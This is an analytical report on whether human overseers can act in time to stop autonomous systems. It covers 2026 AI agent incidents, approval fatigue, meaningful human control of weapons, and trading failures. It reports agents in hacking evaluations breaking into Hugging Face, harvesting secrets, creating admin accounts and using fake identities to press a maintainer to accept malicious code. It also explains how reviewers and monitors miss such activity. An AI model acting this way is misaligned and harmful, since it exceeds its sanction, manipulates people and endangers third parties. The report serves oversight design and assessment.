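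In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to measure how well agents could solve it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters. According to its *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the task in 10 of the runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

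| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Unsanctioned actions began |
| Morning of 28 July | Security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers |
| Within minutes | The evaluation team began to review the agent's activity |
| Within one hour of the alert | Staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines |
| Following hours and days | Staff reviewed all 122 runs |

Staff responded quickly once they got the alert, but the alert came late. Even if the agents first acted just before midnight on 25 July and the alert came at 8 a.m. on the 28th, they had been acting for 56 hours by then. Staff took another hour to respond, which was less than 2% of the total time.

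AISI did not monitor the evaluation as it ran, and its general security monitoring detected the transfers only after they had happened. The transfers were a side effect of what the agent was doing, and staff found the malicious code only when they investigated them. An agent that sent no unusual data might have continued for longer.

The code stayed out of the project because one of its maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, refused it, not because of AISI's response. If the maintainer had accepted the code before the 28th, ending the runs within an hour would have been too late. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

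### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The second incident lasted much longer. While OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, another set of hacking tasks, the agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table follows OpenAI's technical report, which gives times in UTC. The entry for the last action on 13 July instead comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction.

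| Date and time | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of a shared service | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed known weaknesses |
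| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resumed | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action of the intrusion | Hugging Face had cut the agents' network access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A third alert at OpenAI | Staff began to investigate |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI began to stop the runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion |

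If the late-May sighting was the first sign, OpenAI had about 45 days to act before the break-in but took 54 days to begin stopping the runs. That starting point is debatable because the evaluation behind the intrusion came later. If the first sign was instead the 27 June alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym evaluation, OpenAI had about two weeks to act and took just over three.

Human reflexes had nothing to do with this delay. Most of the time went on detection and escalation, which means getting a warning to someone who understands it and has the authority to act. OpenAI missed three chances, each at a different stage:

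- In late May, people noticed the behaviour, but the information did not reach everyone who needed it.
- On 27 June, staff noticed the activity and found where it came from, but decided not to stop it. In a hacking test, strange network activity can easily look like normal work.
- On 5 July, staff acted, but they repaired the service and left the agents' behaviour unexplained. The agents had internet access again by 00:06 on 8 July, about a day after the evaluations resumed.

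OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

Even the final response took 5 hours 34 minutes from the alert to the first stops, during which the agents remained active inside OpenAI's own systems. They read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert, and created an administrator account after 4 hours 45 minutes. Stopping them within an hour, as happened at AISI, would have come before both. OpenAI could not yet see a connection with Hugging Face, which may explain some of the delay, but it did not need to see one to pause a test.

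Shutting down every copy also took time. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of models. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### What delayed Hugging Face

Hugging Face had the harder task because its staff did not know that the attack came from an AI evaluation. Almost 58 hours, most of them on a weekend, passed between the first confirmed leak and the last recorded action.

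noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that several security tools produced signals during the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring eventually connected the signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

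Hugging Face also needed AI to understand what had happened. It first sent the attack logs to commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff switched to a model they could run themselves and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. An organisation that plans to use AI during an emergency should check in advance that the model will do the work.

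### Whether a better monitor would have helped

OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It later found that its current monitor would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even a slow team would have had ample time to pause the run.

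The finding is encouraging, but it comes from a test on past events, when OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. A monitor may do worse on a failure nobody has seen before. Paging staff also does not stop an agent by itself. Staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the evaluation continue.

### How much agents do in 30 minutes

OpenAI now gives responders half an hour after being paged about a severe alert to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity that triggered it. The Hugging Face intrusion gives some idea of what agents can do in that time.

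Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions, according to noze. The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, almost 108 hours later, for an average of about 2.7 actions a minute. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, or about 5.3 a minute.

| Response time | Quietest full day (10 July) | Average | Busiest day (11 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, OpenAI's new limit | 24 actions | About 80 | About 160 |
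| 1 hour, AISI's response | 47 actions | About 160 | About 320 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes, OpenAI's response on 19 July | About 260 actions | About 910 | About 1,780 |

The table applies one incident's rates to other response times, so it only illustrates the scale. The actions came from several agents, and some took place before the agents reached Hugging Face. Many individual actions also achieve very little. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. If each cluster counts as one step, the agents took about 29 steps in an average half-hour.

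An assessor learns more from the time between a warning and the first serious harm than from the number of actions. The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, and by 05:04, 26 minutes later, they had shared working credentials with one another. A team first alerted at the moment of the breach could have followed OpenAI's rule and still been too late to prevent the harm. With an alert a day earlier, the same team would have had plenty of time.

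The full response can also take longer than 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitor detecting something worrying, and the responders' own 30 minutes start only when they are paged. If both steps take the full time allowed, an hour passes before the pause, which then has to take effect.

The new rule's main benefit is that staff who are still unsure after half an hour have to pause the run. On 27 June, they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Pausing is a sensible default for an internal test, where an unnecessary pause causes some delay and wastes some computing time. The rule would be harder to apply to an agent that runs a service people depend on.

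The rule still relies on someone answering the page, so OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if staff do not respond within a short time. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems, which would remove the human delay.

### Approval fatigue

An approval step removes the need for people to react quickly, because the agent has to wait. But nobody could have approved all 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion, which at 30 seconds each would have taken one reviewer 147 hours, or nearly four working weeks. In practice, agents ask for approval of only some actions, but people still receive more requests than they can consider properly.

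Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the result as approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. They give several reasons:

- The user is trying to get a job done with the agent while also checking whether each of its steps is safe.
- The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them.
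- Each decision requires the user to remember what the agent has already done and work out what could go wrong next.
- People tend to accept a computer's suggestion, especially when they see it before forming a view of their own.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who let an agent do the work get less practice at it and become worse at spotting the agent's mistakes. This extends Bainbridge's argument about factories and aircraft to office work. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage close reading.

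One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that authorising an agent's actions is more demanding than judging search results. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Much of their evidence comes from users' own accounts or from other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing, and they suggest the feedback loop as a possibility but have not measured it. The case for approval fatigue is stronger than that for a lasting loss of skill, because researchers have directly tested how people respond to approval requests.

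### What people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs certain commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

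Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which another AI model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Fatigue can explain only part of this result. The testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so regular breaks would not have solved the problem. Most testers probably either did not read the requests closely or did not recognise the danger.

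People also added very little to the automatic check, refusing only six commands that it had allowed. Using both would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the automatic check alone.

Anthropic had an interest in the study's result, because it used the study to support making the automatic check its default setting. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and developers may take more care with their own projects. In an earlier test, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

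A separate experiment also found that users approved actions they should have refused. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do alone and what it had to ask about. The agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task. For 133 of them, the agent stopped and asked, as designed, and the user approved the action. The other 15 ran automatically.

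In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or time pressure rather than justified trust.

Many users remove the approval step. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. An assessor should check how people have set up their agents, because a safety claim based on approval does not apply to sessions without it.

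### Why asking more often can make things worse

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to approve every action can let more harm through, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. A reviewer can read each of five requests, but after approving 300 harmless actions may approve a harmful one too.

Anthropic's figures roughly illustrate the trade-off. Suppose one system asks about every action, and its reviewer, faced with so many requests, refuses 5% of the dangerous ones. A second system asks about only a few actions, and its reviewer refuses 17% of the dangerous ones they see. If the second system asks about 60% of the dangerous actions, its reviewer stops about 10% of all dangerous actions, twice as many as the first. The second system does better as long as it asks about more than about 30% of the dangerous actions.

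Both results are poor, however, and fewer requests will not help if they leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action. For example, sending a file to a colleague looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent has just copied customers' bank details into it.

Denying an agent's request may not stop it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way forward when a user denies a request. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but a user who objects to the goal has to say so or stop the agent.

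*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. Relying more on interruption than approval may be a better use of their attention, but it means they have to stop a harmful action in time.

### Where review worked

The AISI incident shows that a person can stop a harmful action when it requires their approval. The agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The code could not enter the project without that approval, so the maintainer did not have to act quickly.

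The maintainer's task differed from that of Anthropic's testers. The maintainer was reviewing one proposed change to a project they knew well and were responsible for. Examining the change was the maintainer's purpose, while the testers were trying to finish a coding task and the requests interrupted them. The evidence also stayed on the screen for the maintainer, as it does for people who read mammograms.

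We can't tell from one refusal how often maintainers catch malicious code, and another maintainer might have given in to the pressure. But users of Claude Code also seem to review larger decisions more carefully. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. This shows that they don't approve everything out of habit, but some of the rejections are probably about quality or taste rather than safety, so it doesn't show that people would catch a dangerous plan.

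Approval is therefore most credible for a small number of important actions, such as publishing code or deleting a live database, when the reviewer understands the work and has time to examine it. Even then, an assessor should measure how well reviewers perform. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, much as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images. They also suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They warn that employers could misuse these records to judge staff performance, so an organisation should agree in advance how it will use them.

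The earlier advice to test with unannounced failures also applies here. A test of 59 reviewers could support a success rate of 95% only if all of them refused the dangerous request. At the refusal rate in Anthropic's study, about eight of the 59 would refuse.

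## Judging a claim of meaningful human control

Trials can measure how often overseers stop a particular failure, but organisations usually make the broader claim that people remain in control of the system. Debates about weapons usually call this meaningful human control, which requires people to keep enough influence over an autonomous system to direct its actions and answer for them. Writers disagree about how much influence is enough, and few specify in seconds how much time people need to intervene.

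An assessor can test a claim of meaningful human control by asking how people are supposed to exercise that control. If they are supposed to interrupt the system, the claim is false for any failure that leaves them too little time to do so. If they are supposed to control it another way, such as by limiting where it operates, the assessor needs different evidence.

### Where the phrase comes from

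An early and influential use of the phrase is in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British campaign group. The UK government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so the promise meant little until the government explained what kind of control it had in mind. The group asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with three requirements:

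- **Information.** The operator and the planners know about the target area, why the system has suggested a target and what the weapon will do there.
- **Action.** A person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The group warned that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need "specific timely consideration", but it set no minimum time.

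A second Article 36 paper, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), adds that someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is not in control. It also treats limits on time and area as a form of control. For example, a commander can launch a weapon that searches a chosen area and attacks the first object whose heat matches that of a military vehicle. A school bus might also match, but if the area is small and the search is short, the commander can know what else is there.

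UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that other people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". This matters for timing, because people can exercise control over a weapon in general months before anyone fires it, but they have to exercise control over an attack much closer to the event.

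Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, made timing an explicit requirement. They list four things that give people control over a technology: the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent; its users have accurate information; people act in time and can intervene in time; and somebody is accountable for the result. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. No person could act within picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene instead. But they also write that the key is for a person to be capable of intervening, so it is unclear whether they would accept a weapon that only another machine could stop.

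Two philosophers gave the phrase a more exact meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions, both of which a system has to meet:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them. An image classifier failed this condition when it learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. Its answers were usually right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.
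- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

The tracing condition requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. Nobody meets it if programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is not their responsibility, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

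Neither condition includes a time limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that people can be in control without acting close to the event. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. In their account, reaction time is evidence of whether people have control. They argue that people may lack control if they cannot respond appropriately in the circumstances, and that designers need data on whether drivers can do what the design requires of them.

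### The argument from reaction time

None of these accounts rules out a system just because people react slowly. Reaction time counts against a narrower claim, that people control a system because they can interrupt it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If people control a system by interrupting it, an interruption must be able to change the outcome.
2. That requires enough time to act, on at least a stated share of occasions.
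3. For some failures, overseers do not have enough time that often.
4. For those failures, the claim that people control the system by interrupting it is therefore false.

A stop button protects people only if pressing it can affect the outcome. Some philosophers deny that control requires the power to change what happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own, even if they could not have brought about a different result. This may be right about moral responsibility, but it does not support a claim that overseers can interrupt a system.

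An overseer can change the outcome by reducing the harm, even if they can't prevent all of it. In the motorway-exit crash that Li and colleagues reconstructed, the driver braked too late to miss the guardrail but removed about 30% of the car's energy. A manufacturer could honestly claim that drivers can make such a crash less severe, but not that they can prevent it.

People have to choose what success rate to require, because it can't be calculated. Roff and Moyes accept that it is difficult to specify how much control is enough, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that it depends on the context. A rate of 90% might be enough for an agent that sometimes sends clumsy emails, but not for one that could wipe a hospital's records. An overseer who stops three failures out of four still has some control, though less than was claimed.

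Whether overseers have enough time to act is an empirical question, and the answer varies between failures. In Paula and colleagues' curve test, no driver who had left the automation on stayed in the lane, but the overseer of an AI agent may have hours or days to respond.

If failures too fast for a person to respond to are extremely rare, as a designer might argue, the system may well be safe, but its safety comes from reliable automation rather than human control. The designer then needs evidence of how often the automation fails.

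The conclusion means that having an overseer may make no practical difference. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, treats weapons that work too fast for their supervisors as if they had no supervisor. The conclusion does not show that the system is dangerous or that nobody is responsible for it.

### Control exercised in advance

Gunners cannot recall a shell, but most people would say that gunners control where they fire it. Cook makes this point against a 2014 proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for limits on military robots. ICRAC wanted every attacker to have a way to stop an attack quickly. Cook argues that this requirement, taken literally, would outlaw weapons as old as the sling.

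Cook proposes judging a weapon on three factors together: how long it can operate after people lose the ability to stop or divert it, how large and populated its area of operation is, and how well it can tell the right target from the wrong one. The first factor does not measure how quickly people can react. A weapon that does badly on one factor has to do well on the others.

| Weapon | Longest time beyond recall |
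|---|---|
| AMRAAM, a guided air-to-air missile | Several minutes |
| Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and attacks them | 2.5 hours |
| ACTUV, a planned unmanned vessel for hunting submarines | 90 days |
| Land mine | No limit |

The longer this period is, the more the situation can change after the last human decision. A radar that stood alone when a drone took off might have refugees camped beside it two hours later.

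Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, develops the idea for systems that are too fast or too slow for live supervision. The model is a medical directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would do the same for an autonomous system:

1. A commander, lawyers, engineers and other experts rehearse the mission in a simulator. They slow down fast events, such as a cyberattack, and speed up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol, so that they can follow each decision.
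2. They agree on what the system may do, in which conditions and at what risk.
3. The commander signs a document that sets out the permitted missions, the limits, the legal duties and who is responsible for what.
4. The system operates within those limits and records its actions.
5. The commander reviews the record and updates the plan for the next mission.

This gives people time to think, which they lack in an emergency. But it works only for situations the planners foresaw, and organisations often rely on overseers to deal with the rest. Devitt presents it as a method for countries to develop and leaves the specific legal and ethical limits to them.

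Legal scholars disagree about whether advance control is enough. Peter Asaro argues that a person must decide shortly before each attack, while Mark Roorda thinks that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who describe this dispute, agree with Roorda that control does not have to be close in time to the attack. But they doubt that commanders can currently judge everything they would need to, such as whether an enemy could tamper with the software.

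If a designer relies on limits set in advance to control a system, an assessor should ask whether the people who set those limits understood the system, whether the system ever broke them in tests, and how long they remain valid. Reaction times matter only if the designer also expects someone to step in when the limits fail.

### Whether people would decide better

Keeping a person in control may also lead to worse decisions. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that critics of these weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and stays calm. Real people make more mistakes under pressure. In one experiment Heller describes, trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They ignored how common each kind of aircraft was and gave more weight to information that supported their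 conclusions. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees.

Heller therefore prefers "meaningful human certification", a term from the engineer Mary Cummings. Before the fighting starts, while there is time to deliberate, people would choose lawful targets and check that the weapon can attack them reliably.

Two military accidents partly support this view. On 3 July 1988, the US warship Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from a nearby airport. The crew mistook it for a fighter about to attack. Seven minutes after take-off, the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Heller notes that the ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but its operators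 ignored this.

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile system misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A US Defense Science Board task force later reported that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

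If both crews had trusted their computers, the airliner might have survived, but the Tornado's crew would still have died. The Vincennes crew had minutes, and rechecking the altitude would have taken seconds, so their main problem was that they misunderstood the situation. The Patriot crew had only one minute to question a warning that something was about to hit them. Holding fire would have been right in both cases, but the crews thought it might get them killed.

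These accidents and the naval experiment give good reason to doubt human judgement in combat, but they do not show that a machine would do better. Showing that would require testing both on the same task. Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, but that is a forecast. Heller also accepts that people who certify a weapon may trust it too much, though they have more time than people in combat to find their mistakes.

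Even if Heller is right, that does not justify a false claim of human control. A designer who thinks live human control does more harm than good should stop presenting it as a safeguard.

### Short vetoes

Some weapons attack automatically unless a person objects within a short time. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, considers this unacceptable. Sharkey, a computer scientist who chaired ICRAC, distinguishes five levels of control:

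| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting the attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from targets that the system suggests | Acceptable with enough time to deliberate |
| 3 | Approves a target that the system has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a short time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Takes no part in selecting or attacking the target | Unacceptable |

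Sharkey objects to simple approval because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In an experiment by Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, people who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. A short time limit makes this worse because people have no time to question the recommendation.

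Heller quotes a Human Rights Watch report about operators who have only half a second to override a weapon. The average laboratory volunteer needs slightly longer than that to choose between two buttons.

A short veto window can also leave a person blamed for something they could not prevent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that it may be "morally unfair" to hold people responsible when they lacked the knowledge or opportunity that control requires. They add that courts may find such responsibility hard to enforce.

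A weak veto can still be better than none, since operators who stop one wrong attack in ten prevent some harm. But designers and regulators may relax other safeguards because the veto exists. Suppose a regulator allows one wrong attack per 1,000 uses from a weapon without a veto, but lets a weapon with a veto select five wrong targets per 1,000 uses. If operators stop one in ten of these attacks, 4.5 wrong attacks per 1,000 uses still go ahead. An assessor should therefore ask which safeguards the designer left out because a person could object.

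### Systems that only give advice

A person who must approve every action can still lack control. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, apply this idea to decision-support systems, which recommend actions but leave the decision to people. They distinguish two reasons why these people may have too little time.

Sometimes the situation itself leaves little time. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Supporters of AI in early-warning systems hope that faster detection will give leaders longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system may occasionally raise a false alarm, so people have to check its warnings, and they may struggle to see how the system reached them. If AI detects a launch two minutes sooner but checking the warning takes an extra five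 minutes, leaders have three minutes less to decide.

In other cases, an organisation creates the time pressure. Amoroso and colleagues discuss reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call about the Israeli military's use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the reporters that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person the system had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. According to the reports, the system had an error rate of about 10%. The Israeli military has disputed this account.

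The figures come from two reports and may describe different systems, but they show how much review time depends on management. A reviewer checking 100 targets in eight hours could spend nearly five minutes on each. An organisation that allows 20 seconds has chosen that limit, and could instead hire more reviewers or approve fewer targets.

Incentives can make a reviewer even less likely to object. Amoroso and colleagues point out that a reviewer who overrides the system may take the blame if the override goes wrong, whereas one who accepts bad advice can blame the AI. They recommend interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions, clear responsibilities throughout the chain of command, and training that makes users more sceptical.

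An assessor should therefore test these reviewers and people who approve an AI agent's actions in the same way, and test the reviewers at the pace the organisation actually sets.

### What laws and policies require

The main legal texts on human control rarely give a time in seconds. UN Regulation 157 is an exception, with its ten-second warning for drivers.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), in effect since 25 January 2023, requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the previous version did not require a human in the loop. The current version does not require one either.

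The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the period and area that its users intend, or else stop or request further instructions. An operator supervising a weapon must be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This second requirement comes close to comparing the time needed with the time available, but the directive sets no success rate. It also waives an extra review by senior officials for some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, although their operators have very little time. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that an update to the directive is pending.

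Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able, where appropriate, to stop it with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The article does not specify how quickly the person or the system must respond.

Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An assessor should check which date applies to the system. The Act does not cover purely military systems, and Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own safety rules. Article 14 covers an AI agent only if it is used for something the Act counts as high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

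Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They asked the current group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group's 2025 drafts call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. As in Cook's proposal, time refers mainly to how long the weapon operates, and the drafts set no minimum time for a person to intervene.

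A designer could therefore meet the American and European requirements on paper without measuring whether anyone can act in time.

### How to word an honest claim

A claim that people can interrupt a system should name the failure, the person, the time, the success rate and the evidence. It could take this form:

"If [failure] happens in [conditions], [person] can prevent [harm] by [action] at least [percentage] of the time. They have [number] seconds from [first sign] to [point of no return]. The evidence is [trials or data]."

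If the designer cannot fill in the blanks, or the evidence does not support the percentage, the claim has to change. The examples below show how this might work. The figures for the gun and the software agent are invented.

Suppose a warship has a gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically, and it selects a friendly helicopter by mistake. The operator sees this four seconds before the last moment to cancel. If the time needed has a median of seven seconds and the same spread as in the earlier example of an AI agent, the operator would succeed only about 13% of the time. The navy should not claim control by interruption, but it might be able to claim control in advance:

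The operator cannot reliably stop the gun after it selects a wrong target. The captain controls it by deciding when to switch it on and in which directions it may fire. In tests with these limits in place, friendly aircraft flew past 3,000 times, and the gun selected none of them.

If the tests were realistic, they would be evidence that wrong selections occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 passes, but they would not show what happens if the captain sets the wrong limits.

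For a car that steers itself, the manufacturer can use the earlier estimates for a failure in a bend:

"If the steering stops following a 500 m bend at 60 mph without warning, the driver has about 1.1 seconds to respond. A surprised driver takes about 1.7 seconds on average, an estimate based on a simulator study at lower speed, with an allowance for surprise. We therefore do not claim that the driver can keep the car in its lane."

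The manufacturer may be able to make a stronger claim about a slow drift on a straight road, but only with separate evidence.

A company that uses an AI agent might be able to claim more:

"If the agent opens a live database by mistake, the trained employee on duty can cut off its access before it deletes anything in at least 95% of cases. They have 20 seconds to do so after the first wrong command appears on the screen. We tested 59 employees during normal shifts without telling them that a failure would occur, and all succeeded."

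The claim covers only employees who watch one agent at a time, as they did in the trials. If the company gives each employee 20 agents, or installs a new model that starts deleting records after ten seconds, the company has to withdraw the claim until it repeats the trials.

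## What to do when a person cannot be fast enough

If overseers would often be too late, the designer has to change the system or decide not to use it. Rewording the safety claim can make it accurate, but doesn't make the system safer. The designer has six main options, and many systems need more than one.

| Option | When it fits | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop automatically | Software can detect the danger, and stopping is safe | Interruptions when nothing is wrong | It misses the failure or stops the system at a dangerous moment |
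| Slow the system down | Harm builds up over many actions | Work takes longer | One action is enough to cause the harm |
| Make actions reversible | Results do not have to be final immediately | Storage, delays and uncertainty | The effects spread before anyone undoes them |
| Require approval for irreversible actions | Such actions are few and can wait | Reviewers' time | Reviewers approve without checking |
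| Warn earlier | The failure shows signs before it becomes dangerous | More false alarms | Nobody acts on the warning |
| Do not deploy | The harm is severe and nothing else works | The benefits of the system | People use something worse instead |

Financial markets have tried several of these options, because trading software can lose money faster than people can work out what is wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

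On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital began to flood the stock market with unintended orders. The US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), attributes this to an incomplete software update. A technician had missed one of eight servers when updating the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new software switched it on. The old code no longer checked whether an order was complete, so it kept trading.

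In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 e-mails that named the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Technicians looked for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

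An automatic limit would have stopped the trading without anyone first diagnosing the fault. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have taken effect within about a second. A limit that low might have interrupted normal trading, because the account held positions from several sources. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the software after about 40 seconds. If losses had grown in line with the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then.

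### The five-second pause in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling when a fund started a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, investigated the crash that followed. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of their report.

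| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program began to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 p.m. | The futures price fell by about 3% |
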